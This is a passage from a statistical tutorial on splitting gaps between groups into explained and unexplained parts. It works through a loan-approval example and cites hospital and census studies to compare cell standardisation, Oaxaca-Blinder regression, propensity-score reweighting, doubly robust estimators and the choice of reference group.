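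In the loan example, weighting by A's mix gives an adjusted gap of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points. The shares in step 3 can also come from a third population, as when the Registrar-General used the 1881 census.

Calculating the adjusted gap by cells needs no model, and anyone can check the result cell by cell. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of covariates. Ten yes-or-no covariates make 1,024 cells, and many will contain few or no people from one of the groups. Regression and weighting avoid this problem by assuming that outcomes, or the chance of belonging to a group, follow a simple pattern across the covariates.

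### Predicting with a regression (Oaxaca-Blinder)

1. Using only B's members, regress the outcome on the covariates. With one covariate, this gives a line m̂<sub>B</sub>(x) = a<sub>B</sub> + b<sub>B</sub>x.
2. Use this regression to predict an outcome for every member of A.
3. Average the predictions to get S:

S = (1/N<sub>A</sub>) Σ m̂<sub>B</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), summed over the N<sub>A</sub> members of A.

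Let h be 1 for an applicant with high debt and 0 for one with low debt. B's regression is 0.80 − 0.35h. A fifth of A's applicants have high debt, so their average prediction is 0.80 − 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.73, which matches the result from the cells.

Splitting the gap doesn't require a regression for A, as Popli (2022) points out in *Decompositions*. Fitting one anyway shows how A's advantage varies with debt. A's regression is 0.90 − 0.40h, so

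unexplained part = (0.90 − 0.80) + 0.2 × (−0.40 + 0.35) = 0.09

explained part = (0.2 − 0.6) × (−0.35) = 0.14.

Researchers in health and policy often use the linear probability model, which fits a straight line, for yes-or-no outcomes, although it can predict approval chances above 100% or below zero for some applicants. The steps also work with any other kind of regression. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) applies them with logistic regression, boosted decision trees, a small neural network and a pretrained transformer. With nonlinear models like these, the analyst has to predict for each person and then average, because entering A's average covariates into the model generally gives the wrong answer.

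Many analysts instead fit a single regression to everybody, with the covariates and a marker for group, and report the marker's coefficient as the adjusted gap. For the loans, with 1,000 applicants in each group, this coefficient is 8.2 points, which matches neither the 9 points over A's mix nor the 7 over B's. By a formula in Flachaire and Picard's *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025), the coefficient is an average of the gaps in the cells, with each cell weighted by its size times A's share of it times B's share of it. Among cells of the same size, those where the groups are most evenly mixed therefore count most. If B had only 100 applicants, with the same mix of debts and the same approval rates, the coefficient would fall to 7.3 points even though the lender had not changed its behaviour. Fitting a separate regression to each group avoids this problem.

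### Weighting one group to resemble the other

In a 1996 study of American wages, John DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux proposed a different procedure, which keeps each person's outcome unchanged but changes the person's weight. The *propensity score* e(x) is the probability that someone with covariates x belongs to a given group, here A.

1. Pool the two groups and mark each person as A or B.
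2. Fit a logistic regression, or a similar model, that predicts the mark from the covariates. Its predicted probabilities are the estimated propensity scores.
3. Give each member of B the weight

w(x) = [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] · (N<sub>B</sub> / N<sub>A</sub>).

4. Take the weighted average of B's outcomes to get S.

Suppose again that each group has 1,000 applicants. The low-debt applicants are 800 from A and 400 from B, so e = 2/3, the odds of belonging to A are 2, and the weight is 2. The high-debt applicants are 200 from A and 600 from B, so e = 1/4 and the weight is 1/3. The weighted average is

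(400 × 2 × 80% + 600 × 1/3 × 45%) / 1,000 = 73%.

A weight of 2 makes one person count as two. *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (2023) explains that this corrects for having too few such people in the group. After weighting, the 400 low-debt applicants in B count as 800 and the 600 high-debt applicants count as 200, which matches A's mix.

The ratio N<sub>B</sub>/N<sub>A</sub> corrects for the groups' sizes. If B had only 100 applicants, the odds would be 20 and 10/3, but multiplying them by 100/1,000 would again give 2 and 1/3. In general the weight equals p<sub>A</sub>(x)/p<sub>B</sub>(x), the share of A that falls in cell x divided by the share of B that does. Because the correction is the same for everyone, the analyst can leave it out if the software rescales the weights to add up to one.

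### When the three procedures agree

Regression and cell averages agree on the loans because debt is recorded in categories, as Oaxaca and Sierminska showed. *Propensity Score Reweighting and Changes in Wage Distributions* (DiNardo, 2002) proves that weighting also gives the same answer in this case if no cell is empty and the models include an indicator for every cell, which with several covariates means one for every combination of their values. With continuous covariates, the results should be close if the propensity model is flexible enough.

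*Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences* (Giesecke and Jann, 2024), a set of course notes, compares the wages of 4,184 private-sector and 1,274 public-sector employees in Germany, all aged 25 to 55. The covariates are years of education and of full-time experience. Log wages were 0.134 lower on average in the private sector, or roughly 13%. Under the private sector's wage structure, the part explained by education and experience is 0.127 by weighting and 0.126 by regression, nearly the whole gap in both cases.

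Weighting also lets analysts check whether the weighted group resembles the other before they look at the outcomes. Private-sector employees had 12.4 years of education on average, compared with 14.1 in the public sector. After weighting, the private-sector average was also 14.1. If a covariate still differs, the propensity model needs more terms, such as squares and interactions. Checking only averages isn't enough, because two groups can have the same average but very different spreads.

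### Why the regression is also a weighting method

The average of a regression's predictions is always a weighted sum of the outcomes used to fit it. With one covariate, the Oaxaca-Blinder procedure gives a member of B the weight

w(x) = 1 + (x − x̄<sub>B</sub>)(x̄<sub>A</sub> − x̄<sub>B</sub>) / Var<sub>B</sub>(x),

where x̄ is a group's average and Var<sub>B</sub>(x) is the variance of the covariate in B. This is a special case of a formula for any number of covariates in Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta's *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021). For the loans, the averages of h are 0.6 for B and 0.2 for A, and the variance in B is 0.24. The formula gives 1 + (−0.6)(−0.4)/0.24 = 2 for low debt and 1 + (0.4)(−0.4)/0.24 = 1/3 for high debt, the same weights as before.

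The economist Patrick Kline showed in *Oaxaca-Blinder as a Reweighting Estimator* (2011) that, in general, the weights implied by the Oaxaca-Blinder procedure are the best linear approximation to the correct weights, which are proportional to the odds of belonging to A. The procedure is therefore equivalent to weighting with a linear model of those odds, whereas the standard weighting procedure uses a logistic model.

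The procedure therefore works if either of two conditions holds. If B's average outcome is a linear function of the covariates, the predictions are right and the weights don't matter. If the odds are linear in the covariates, the weights are right, and S is right even if B's average outcome is not linear. Statisticians call such a method *doubly robust*.

The weakness of a straight line is that it can go below zero, while true odds can't. Suppose debts follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of $10,000 and averages of $20,000 in A and $30,000 in B:

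| Debt of an applicant in B | Weight implied by the regression | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $20,000 | 2 | 1.6 |
| $30,000 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $40,000 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $50,000 | −1 | 0.1 |

An applicant who owes $50,000 has a weight of −1, so approving them lowers the estimated approval rate for a group B with A's debts. The approval makes the fitted line less steep, which lowers it at $20,000. If approval falls linearly with debt, this is a legitimate use of the information. If it doesn't, applicants quite unlike most of A can distort the estimate, and S can fall outside the range of the observed outcomes.

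Kline warns that double robustness offers little reassurance to someone who thinks both models are only approximations. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta add that the kind of propensity model under which linear regression has the right weights is not very realistic, since it can produce probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. But mistakes in the weights cause bias only if they are correlated with outcomes, because, as Kline shows, the resulting error in S is the average over B of the weight error times the outcome.

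An earlier version of the paper, *Blinder-Oaxaca as a Reweighting Estimator*, tests the procedure against an experimental result. The National Supported Work programme, an American job scheme, raised men's later earnings by about $1,800 a year relative to the experiment's control group. Kline replaced that control group with poor and recently unemployed men from a national survey, who earned $635 more than the participants. Adjusting for background and past earnings gave estimated effects of $1,701 with Oaxaca-Blinder, $1,440 with logistic weights and $1,369 with a single regression. Oaxaca-Blinder came closest even though many of its weights were negative. The test shows that adjustment helped, but the standard errors, between $700 and $900, are too large to rank the methods.

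The implied weights depend only on the covariates and group membership, so an auditor can calculate them before seeing any outcomes. *lmw* (2023) describes an R package that does this. Large negative weights are a sign that the result relies on the straight line rather than on comparable people.

### Combining predictions and weights

An analyst can also combine a prediction model and a weighting model explicitly, and each can then correct the other's mistakes:

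S = average over A of m̂<sub>B</sub>(x) + average over B of w(x) · [Y − m̂<sub>B</sub>(x)].

The first term is the regression estimate. The second term weights the model's errors for the members of B, known as residuals, to match A's mix. If the predictions are too low for people like A's members, the weighted residuals show by how much.

Suppose the analyst's prediction model for B ignores debt and predicts 59% for everyone. The first term is then 59%. The residuals are 80 − 59 = 21 points for low debt and 45 − 59 = −14 points for high debt. With the correct weights, their average is

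0.4 × 2 × 21 + 0.6 × 1/3 × (−14) = 14 points,

which brings the total back to 73%. If the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the residuals average zero at each debt level, so the total is again 73%. But if the model ignores debt and every weight is 1, the correction is zero and S stays at 59%, so one of the two models must be right.

Combining the two models still helps if both are slightly wrong. Suppose each is a tenth of the way from the correct values to the useless ones, so that the predictions are 77.9% and 46.4% and the weights are 1.9 and 0.4. Using either the predictions or the weights alone gives 71.6%, an error of 1.4 points. The combination gives 72.9%, an error of 0.14 points, because the two models' errors multiply and leave a tenth of a tenth of the full error. Econometricians call this insensitivity to small mistakes *Neyman orthogonality*. In the regression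 setting, *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains it as using only the variation in the outcome and in group membership that the covariates can't predict.

This property lets an analyst use machine learning for both models. Random forests and neural networks can fit complicated patterns, but their predictions have some bias and improve slowly as the sample grows, so an estimate made from those predictions alone can have a misleading confidence interval. With the combined formula, each model's error only has to shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the number of people. The product of the two errors then shrinks faster than one over the square root of that number, which is the rate at which sampling error shrinks.

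A flexible model can also memorise the outcomes of the people used to train it. Their residuals would then be close to zero and the correction would disappear. *Cross-fitting* prevents this by never using a model on the people it learned from:

1. Divide everyone at random into several parts, such as five.
2. Set one part aside. On the rest, train a model of B's outcomes and a model of the propensity score.
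3. Use these models to calculate predictions, residuals and weights for the people in the part set aside, and estimate the unexplained part from them.
4. Repeat this for every part and average the estimates.

In step 3, the unexplained part is A's average residual minus B's weighted average residual. Both sets of residuals come from the model of B's outcomes.

The combined formula has to suit the reference the analyst has chosen. Flachaire and Picard compare a version that uses a separate model for each group with one that uses a single model fitted to both groups. For the decomposition described here, only the version with separate models is insensitive to small mistakes. In their simulations, the single-model version converged on the right answer, but more slowly than its confidence interval narrowed, so with more data the interval became less likely to contain the true value.

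Combining a regression model with a weighting model does not guarantee an improvement over ordinary regression. Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression*, study a popular variant that chooses the weights directly to make the groups' covariates match. They prove that when both models are linear, with penalties that keep the coefficients small, the combination is equivalent to a single linear regression. With some settings of the weighting model's penalty, this is exactly the ordinary unpenalised regression, as happened when they reanalysed data from the National Supported Work programme. An auditor should therefore report the simple regression alongside the combined estimate and explain any large difference.

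### Distributions and quantiles

Two groups can have the same average but different distributions. They might pay the same average price for insurance, for example, while one includes many more people who pay very high prices. For a yes-or-no decision, the approval rate fully describes the distribution, but for wages, prices and risk scores it can be worth comparing medians, extremes or whole distributions.

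Weighting extends easily to statistics other than averages, and DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux developed it for this purpose. Once each member of group B has a weight, the analyst can calculate any statistic from the weighted outcomes, such as a median, a variance or a smoothed histogram. Subtraction then gives the explained and unexplained parts of the gap, as it does for averages.

In the German data, wages were more unequal in the private sector, where a worker at the 90th percentile earned 3.5 times as much as one at the 10th, compared with 2.9 times in the public sector. Weighting the private-sector workers to match the public sector's education and experience raises their ratio to 3.8. The part of the difference in inequality explained by education and experience is therefore negative.

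Giesecke and Jann repeated the analysis with two other kinds of weights. Entropy balancing chooses weights that make the averages, variances and covariances of the covariates match exactly. Nearest-neighbour matching compares each public-sector worker with at least five private-sector workers, chosen for having the closest education and experience.

| | Average log wage | Log of the 90/10 ratio |
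|---|---|---|
| Gap, private minus public | −0.134 | 0.182 |
| Explained part, logistic weights | −0.127 | −0.083 |
| Explained part, entropy balancing | −0.125 | −0.059 |
| Explained part, nearest neighbours | −0.122 | −0.114 |

The three methods nearly agree on the average, but for the 90/10 ratio the largest estimate is almost twice the smallest. Extreme percentiles depend on fewer people, so small differences in the weights affect them more. All three methods agree on the sign, but these data can't support much more than that.

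Regression can also handle quantiles, with more work. Popli describes a method by José Machado and José Mata that fits regressions for many quantiles and simulates the distribution one group would have with the other's covariates. Another method, by Sergio Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, replaces each person's outcome Y with

q + (t − 1[Y ≤ q]) / f(q),

where q is the quantile of interest, t is its level (0.5 for the median), 1[Y ≤ q] is 1 for people at or below q and 0 for others, and f(q) is the height of the distribution's curve at q. The average of this new variable is q itself, so the analyst can run the usual Oaxaca-Blinder steps on it. The straight-line approximation is good only for small changes in the covariates, so Popli recommends combining the method with weighting.

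### Why odds ratios are hard to compare

Auditors of yes-or-no decisions often fit one logistic regression and report an *odds ratio*. The odds of approval are the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. Unlike a standardised gap, an odds ratio can change when the analyst adds a covariate, even if the groups have the same covariate mix.

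Suppose that half of each group has low debt, and that the approval rates are as follows:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 3 |
| High debt | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 3 |
| All applicants | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 2.3 |

Debt explains none of this gap, because the groups have the same debts. The standardised gap is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 25 = 20 points, the same as the crude gap. But a logistic regression gives an odds ratio of 2.3 without debt and 3 with it. An auditor who saw only these odds ratios might conclude that differences in debt had been masking part of the disparity.

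The two odds ratios differ because odds rise faster and faster as a probability approaches 100%, so the odds for a whole group are not the average of the odds for its parts. Statisticians call this property *non-collapsibility*. Both ratios are correct, but the 3 compares applicants with the same debt, while the 2.3 compares the groups as a whole. Comparing odds ratios from models with different covariates, or from lenders whose records differ, can therefore mislead.

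The New York frisks may be an example of this. Adjusting for risk raised the odds ratio from about 1.7 to about 2, but raised the gap by only one or two percentage points, to about 15. With White pedestrians frisked at a rate of 44%, a 15-point gap corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8. Part of the rise in the odds ratio could come from the odds scale, although the two versions of the study also used different risk models.

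The analyst can fix this by keeping the logistic regression but reporting standardised rates. This means fitting the regression in each group, predicting every person's probability of approval, and averaging the probabilities over the reference mix. Averaging the covariates before predicting can give the wrong rate. In the table, A's odds of approval are 9 for low debt and 1 for high debt. Entering the average debt into A's regression gives odds of 3, or an approval rate of 75%, whereas averaging the two probabilities gives the correct 70%.

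### Standard errors

A standard error measures how much the estimated gap would typically vary from one set of applicants to another. It matters even when the auditor has every application from a given year, if the question is how the lender treats applicants in general and not only how it treated that year's applicants.

The most general way to calculate it is the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw N<sub>A</sub> people at random from A and N<sub>B</sub> from B, putting each person back after each draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
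2. Repeat the whole calculation on the new sample, including fitting the regression or the propensity model.
3. Do this many times, such as 1,000. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

Fitting the models only once and resampling the averages leaves out the uncertainty in the models. If people's outcomes are related, for instance because one loan officer handled several applications, the analyst should resample whole sets of related applications instead of individual ones.

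For Oaxaca-Blinder there is also a formula. Kline (2014), in *A Note on Variance Estimation for the Oaxaca Estimator*, identifies three sources of sampling error in the unexplained part: A's average outcome, the coefficients of B's regression, and A's average covariates. When people's outcomes are independent, the squared standard error is approximately

Var<sub>A</sub>(Y − m̂<sub>B</sub>(x)) / N<sub>A</sub> + the variance of B's regression line at A's average covariates.

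With 1,000 loan applicants in each group, the standard error of the 9-point unexplained part is 2.0 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 13 points. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from the approval rate of B's low-debt applicants, because there are only 400 of them and they count as 800.

Researchers often treat the covariate averages as known exactly. Kline shows that this usually makes the standard error of the unexplained part too large. Suppose the sample of A happens to include unusually many people with high debt. A's approval rate will then be too low, but so will the rate predicted from B's regression, and the two errors largely cancel in the difference. An analyst who treats the average debt as fixed misses this cancellation. The standard error was 6 to 7% too large in Kline's simulations, and it would be about 3% too large for the loans.

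Treating the groups' debts as known is riskier for the explained part, because that part comes directly from the difference in average covariates. The standard error of the 14 points is 1.3 points, but this shortcut reduces it to 1.1, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Kline also gives a way to get the correct standard error of the unexplained part from ordinary software. The analyst replaces each outcome in A with its residual from B's regression and leaves B's outcomes as they are. The analyst then regresses this new variable on a marker for A and on B's covariates, without a constant. The marker's coefficient is the unexplained part, and the output also contains the variances needed for the formula. The method can also allow for related outcomes if there are enough sets of related people. In simulations with ten people per set, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm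 rate had a rate of 6.5% with 25 sets and 4.9% with 100.

The two parts of a gap can differ greatly in precision. Among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, Quintero and colleagues found that men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's, with a standard error of 2.3. With women as the reference group, the explained part was 2.1 points with a standard error of 0.7, and the unexplained part was 1.4 points with a standard error of 2.5. The data therefore give fairly clear evidence that the men's condition at admission, as valued by the women's regression, put them at greater risk, but almost no evidence about whether men and women in the same condition had different death rates. Reporting that the covariates "explain 60% of the gap" would hide this difference in precision.

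An auditor who has to collect data should consider beforehand how precise the estimate will be. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for crude gaps. An auditor needs about 2,200 applicants, half from each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between approval rates of 80% and 75% at the usual 5% significance level. An adjusted gap can require many more if a few members of one group receive most of that group's weight.

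## Choosing the population over which the groups are compared

Cells, regression and weighting can each average the gap between two groups over any reference mix, so the analyst has to choose a mix. In the loan example, the unexplained part of the gap is 9 points when averaged over A's debts and 7 when averaged over B's. Economists call this the *index number problem*, after a similar problem in measuring inflation, where the result depends on whether the statistician prices last year's shopping basket or this year's.

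### What each mix measures

| Reference mix | Question about the lender | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| A's | How far would A's approval rate fall if the lender treated A's applicants like B's applicants with the same debt? | 9 points |
| B's | How far would B's approval rate rise if the lender treated B's applicants like A's applicants with the same debt? | 7 points |
| Both groups pooled | How far apart would the overall approval rates be if the lender used A's rates for everyone, or B's rates for everyone? | 8 points |
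| Overlap | How large is the gap among applicants whose debts are common in both groups? | 8.2 points |

The last two figures assume 1,000 applicants in each group. In *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions*, Słoczyński calls the first three quantities the average gain of the advantaged group, the average loss of the disadvantaged group, and the average outcome gap.

B's mix suits a complaint made on behalf of B. Słoczyński points out that if an employer had to start paying women as it pays men, the women's total shortfall would be the number of women times the average pay gap over their own mix. The same calculation for 1,000 applicants from B gives 70 missing approvals. Using A's mix would give 90, but only by treating B's applicants as if they had A's lighter debts.

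An auditor comparing several lenders, or one lender over several years, needs to average the gaps over the same mix of debt levels each time. Suppose a second lender has the same approval rates at each level of debt, but half of its applicants from B have low debt. Averaged over its own B applicants, its gap is 7.5 points, compared with 7 for the first lender, although the two lenders treat people identically. Any common mix would give both lenders the same gap. Comparisons of a model's errors can use a shared distribution for the same reason.

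Analysts using software for the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition usually specify a reference group rather than a covariate mix. The software averages the unexplained part over the other group's mix, so an analyst who wants to know how much B's applicants lose has to specify A as the reference.

### How the choice can reverse the sign

Suppose the two groups have the same debts as before, but the lender's approval rates are different:

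| | Low debt | High debt | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approval rate | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Group B, approval rate | 80% | 60% | 68% |
| Gap | 10 points | −20 points | 12 points |

The unexplained part is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points over A's mix and 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 points over B's mix. Two auditors could therefore use the same records and report opposite results, one that the lender favours A and the other that it favours B. Both calculations are correct, and more data would not reconcile them. The lender favours A's applicants when debt is low and B's when debt is high, so the average is positive only if more than two-thirds of the mix has low debt.

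In a regression, the same reversal appears as two lines that cross. With h = 1 for high debt, A's line is 0.90 − 0.50h and B's is 0.80 − 0.20h. They cross at h = 1/3, which lies between A's average of 0.2 and B's average of 0.6. With one covariate and straight lines, the unexplained part changes sign exactly when the lines cross between the two groups' averages. If the gap has the same sign in every cell, no mix can reverse it, so an analyst can check whether a reversal is possible by first looking at the sign of the gap in each cell.

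The explained part can change sign too. With one covariate, this requires the covariate to raise the outcome in one group and lower it in the other. With several, it can happen when the covariates' relative weights differ between the groups. Suppose A's applicants have less debt than B's but also lower incomes, and the lender gives more weight to debt when it judges B and more weight to income when it judges A. The explained part can then favour A when calculated with B's approval rates and favour B when calculated with A's.

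### Reversals in hospital and census data

Quintero and colleagues looked for such reversals in the death rates of men and women in intensive care. They made 139 subsets of 3,429 patients from PhysioNet, a public archive of medical data. Some subsets contained patients with similar ages or vital signs, and 100 were random samples of 50% or 30% of the patients. The covariates were age, type of intensive-care unit, and four measurements at admission: heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output.

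For each subset, they split the gap once with women as the reference group and once with men. They counted a flip if either the explained or the unexplained part changed sign. They did this with five models, including TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables of data.

| Model | Subsets with a flip, out of 139 | Significant at the 5% level | Significant at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
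| Linear regression | 27 | 2 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 | 6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 62 | 10 | 3 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 | 5 |

A sign flip counts as significant here if at least one of the two estimates differs significantly from zero, so the sign of the other may still be uncertain. Most of the significant flips were in the explained part. For linear regression and TabPFN, no flips in the unexplained part were significant at the 5% level.

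We can't infer from these counts how often reversals would occur in other studies. The subsets share patients, so one chance pattern can appear in dozens of them. When a part of the gap is close to zero, sampling error alone can also give its two estimates different signs. The flexible models may have produced more reversals partly because they fitted more of the noise.

The 816 patients with moderately raised heart rates, whose figures the previous section gave with women as the reference group, provide one of the significant flips for linear regression:

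| Reference group | Explained part (standard error) | Unexplained part (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.1 points (0.7) | 1.4 points (2.5) |
| Men | −0.7 points (1.1) | 4.2 points (2.5) |

The men were on average 3.9 years older. In the women's regression, each year of age raises the risk of death by about 0.4 points, so the age gap accounts for most of the 2.1 points. In the men's regression, age makes almost no difference. A doctor who saw only the first row might investigate why men arrive in worse condition, while one who saw only the second might investigate the care they receive.

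But an estimate of −0.7 with a standard error of 1.1 is weak evidence of a real reversal, since the true value could be zero or slightly above. With the boosted trees and TabPFN, the explained part was positive for either reference group and larger when the reference was men. There are too few patients to tell even which reference group gives the larger explained part.

The census results are harder to attribute to chance because the samples are typically much larger. Using records of 871,849 full-time American workers from 2016, Quintero and colleagues compared Black and white workers, men and women, and people born in the country and abroad, within separate states and industries. With linear regression, 35 of 217 comparisons of earnings had a flip, 11 of them significant at the 5% level. For health insurance, 60 of 183 comparisons had a flip, 33 of them significant. With boosted trees,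 the number of flips for earnings fell to 29, so more flexible models do not always produce more flips.

Quintero and colleagues also prove that reversals can occur even with large samples and well-fitting models. They rescale each covariate so that its average is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, which makes the explained part equal to the sum of the reference group's coefficients. They assume that every coefficient is equally likely to take any value between −M and M, independently in the two groups. Each sum is then as likely to be positive as negative, so switching the reference group reverses the sign of the explained part in half of all cases. The sign of the unexplained part reverses in a quarter of cases with one covariate, and this proportion approaches a half as the number of covariates grows.

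The proof shows that reversals are a practical concern, but one half is not a realistic estimate of how often they occur. For the loans, the assumption would mean that heavy debt is as likely to help A's applicants as to hurt them, whatever it does to B's. In practice, most covariates affect both groups in the same direction. With linear regression, the explained part changed sign in only 11 of the 139 hospital subsets. Quintero and colleagues acknowledge that real coefficients probably do not follow the uniform distribution they assume.

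They advise analysts always to report the decomposition with each group as the reference. Many published studies report only one, often without giving a reason. Reporting both takes almost no extra work and makes it harder for an analyst to choose whichever result they prefer. Quintero and colleagues go further and doubt that the two directions represent different policy questions when comparing two hospitals. Słoczyński's approach seems more helpful here, because a hospital that wants to know how its own patients would have fared under another hospital's care needs an average over its own patients, and the other direction answers a question about the other hospital's patients.

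### Averaging the two results or separating the interaction

Analysts often avoid choosing a reference by averaging the two results, as Kitagawa's formula does and as the economist Cordelia Reimers proposed for wages in 1983. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors, give the same average. Each contributor's share is its average effect over every order in which the contributors could be added. Here the contributors are the mix and the conditional outcomes, so there are two orders, each corresponding to one choice of reference.

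The average is 8 points for the original loans and −2 points for the reversed example. Quintero and colleagues object that averaging hides important information, since results of 4 and −8 have the same average as two results of −2. With 4 and −8, the lender treats the groups very differently at each level of debt, while with two results of −2 it may be slightly harsher on A throughout. The average is itself the gap over a mix halfway between A's and B's, but a reader needs the two original figures to know whether the choice of mix matters.

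Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends reporting the interaction separately instead. The study examines changes over time in the share of couples with the same level of education, which can come from changes in how many men and women have each level, changes in people's preferences for a similar partner, or the interaction of the two. In Romania between 1977 and 1992, changing preferences alone reduced the share of such couples, but adding the interaction to that effect made it positive. The results for France and Hungary in some later periods also depended on which effect the interaction was added to.

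Keeping the interaction separate works well for changes over time, because the earlier date is a natural starting point, but a comparison between two groups has no such starting point. In the reversed loan example, starting from B's figures gives 8 points for the debts, −8 for the approval rates and 12 for the interaction. Starting from A's gives 20, 4 and −12. The effect of the approval rates still changes sign, so the three-part version shows the disagreement without resolving it.

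### The mix implied by a single regression

Fitting one regression to everybody, with the covariates and a marker for group, seems to avoid the choice altogether. But the marker's coefficient, as the previous section explained, is itself a weighted average of the gaps in the cells. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, show that with an indicator for every cell, each cell's weight is

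n<sub>A</sub> · n<sub>B</sub> / (n<sub>A</sub> + n<sub>B</sub>),

where n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of people from each group in that cell. This is the weight that gives the most precise overall estimate if outcomes vary equally in every cell. A gap between 500 people and 500 others is more precise than one between 990 and 10.

In the original loan example, with 1,000 applicants in each group, the weights are 800 × 400 / 1,200 = 267 for low debt and 200 × 600 / 800 = 150 for high debt, or 64% and 36% of the total. The coefficient is therefore 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 5 = 8.2 points, the overlap figure in the first table of this section. In the reversed example, the same weights give −0.8 points, and an auditor who reported only that figure would probably conclude that the lender treats the groups almost equally.

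The implied mix also depends on the sizes of the groups. Słoczyński shows that the coefficient is approximately

(B's share of people) × (average gap over A's mix) + (A's share of people) × (average gap over B's mix).

When one group is much smaller than the other, the weights bring the coefficient close to the average over the smaller group's mix. This is why the coefficient for the original loans fell to 7.3 points, near the average of 7 over B's mix, when B had only 100 applicants.

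Słoczyński's examples show that this can matter in practice. In a national survey of American children starting kindergarten, 19% were Black and 81% white. The single regression, which adjusts for family background and other covariates, gives a gap in maths scores of 0.08 standard deviations. The gap is 0.05 when averaged over the Black children's mix of covariates, 0.18 over the white children's, and 0.16 over everyone's. Taking the regression coefficient as the average gap among all the children would therefore underestimate that gap by half.

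Among the 460 men from the National Supported Work programme whose wages Słoczyński analysed, 87% were Black. With one set of covariates, the racial gap in log wages is 0.13 in the single regression, 0.10 when averaged over the white men's mix of covariates, and 0.28 when averaged over the Black men's. The regression result is now close to the average over the white men's mix, as the formula predicts. But the standard errors are about 0.13 to 0.15, and adding squared and cubed terms considerably narrows the difference between the two averages. In the much larger Current Population Survey, the choice of mix changed the racial wage gap by at most about 3 log points in any year from 2000 to 2017.

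### Pooled coefficients

In the Oaxaca-Blinder literature, another way to avoid choosing a group is to create a set of reference outcomes from both groups. Flachaire and Picard show that the main proposals have the same form. The reference outcome at each covariate value is

m<sub>R</sub>(x) = w(x) · m<sub>A</sub>(x) + [1 − w(x)] · m<sub>B</sub>(x),

and the unexplained part is then

Σ p<sub>A</sub>(x) · [1 − w(x)] · gap(x) + Σ p<sub>B</sub>(x) · w(x) · gap(x),

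where gap(x) is m<sub>A</sub>(x) − m<sub>B</sub>(x). Setting w to 0 makes B the reference group and gives the average over A's mix. Setting it to 1 does the opposite, and setting it to 1/2 gives Reimers's average.

Jeremiah Cotton proposed in 1988 that w should be A's share of the population. Słoczyński shows that, for an average over everybody, this puts the weights on the wrong groups, much as the single regression does. With 1,000 applicants in A and 100 in B, Cotton's method gives an unexplained part of 7.2 points, whereas the average over all 1,100 applicants is 8.8 points. To get 8.8 points, the analyst must set w to B's share. Most applicants belong to A, and the comparison for each of them uses B's approval rate, so B's rates need most of the weight in the reference outcome.

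David Neumark's method, also from 1988, fits one regression to both groups together, without a group indicator. Flachaire and Picard show that this amounts to setting w(x) to the propensity score. For the loans, the pooled approval rates are 86.7% for low debt and 46.3% for high debt. The explained part is 0.4 × (86.7 − 46.3) = 16.2 points, which leaves 6.8 points unexplained. This is smaller than the unexplained gap over A's mix, B's mix or any mix between them.

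The unexplained part shrinks because most low-debt applicants belong to A, so the pooled approval rate for low debt already includes much of A's advantage. The method counts that advantage as an effect of debt. In general, Neumark's figure equals

(1 − R²) × (the overlap-weighted gap),

where R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the covariates predict. For the loans, R² is 1/6 and 5/6 × 8.2 = 6.8. If the lender approved A's applicants exactly 10 points more often at every level of debt, the method would still report an unexplained part of only 8.3 points.

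| | Original loans, 1,000 applicants in B | Original loans, 100 applicants in B | Reversed example, 1,000 applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over A's mix | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Over B's mix | 7 | 7 | −8 |
| Average of the two | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Cotton's weights | 8 | 7.2 | −2 |
| Over everyone's mix | 8 | 8.8 | −2 |
| Single regression with a marker for group | 8.2 | 7.3 | −0.8 |
| Neumark's pooled coefficients | 6.8 | 6.7 | −0.7 |

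Flachaire and Picard give the example of hair length, which predicts gender well but has nothing to do with pay. Adding it to the covariates would leave the gap calculated over either group's covariate mix unchanged but would push Neumark's figure towards zero. They recommend that anyone using the method report R² and exclude covariates that predict only group membership.

Flachaire and Picard nevertheless defend Neumark's reference because, unlike the others, it comes from an economic theory. In Neumark's model, employers may both favour men and disfavour women, and the fair wage for a type of job depends on how many men and women do it. This theory can justify the method for wages. But they concede that with many covariates, the method implies a separate labour market for every combination of covariate values, with no movement between markets. An auditor of loan approvals has no comparable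 theory, so the 6.8 points are hard to interpret.

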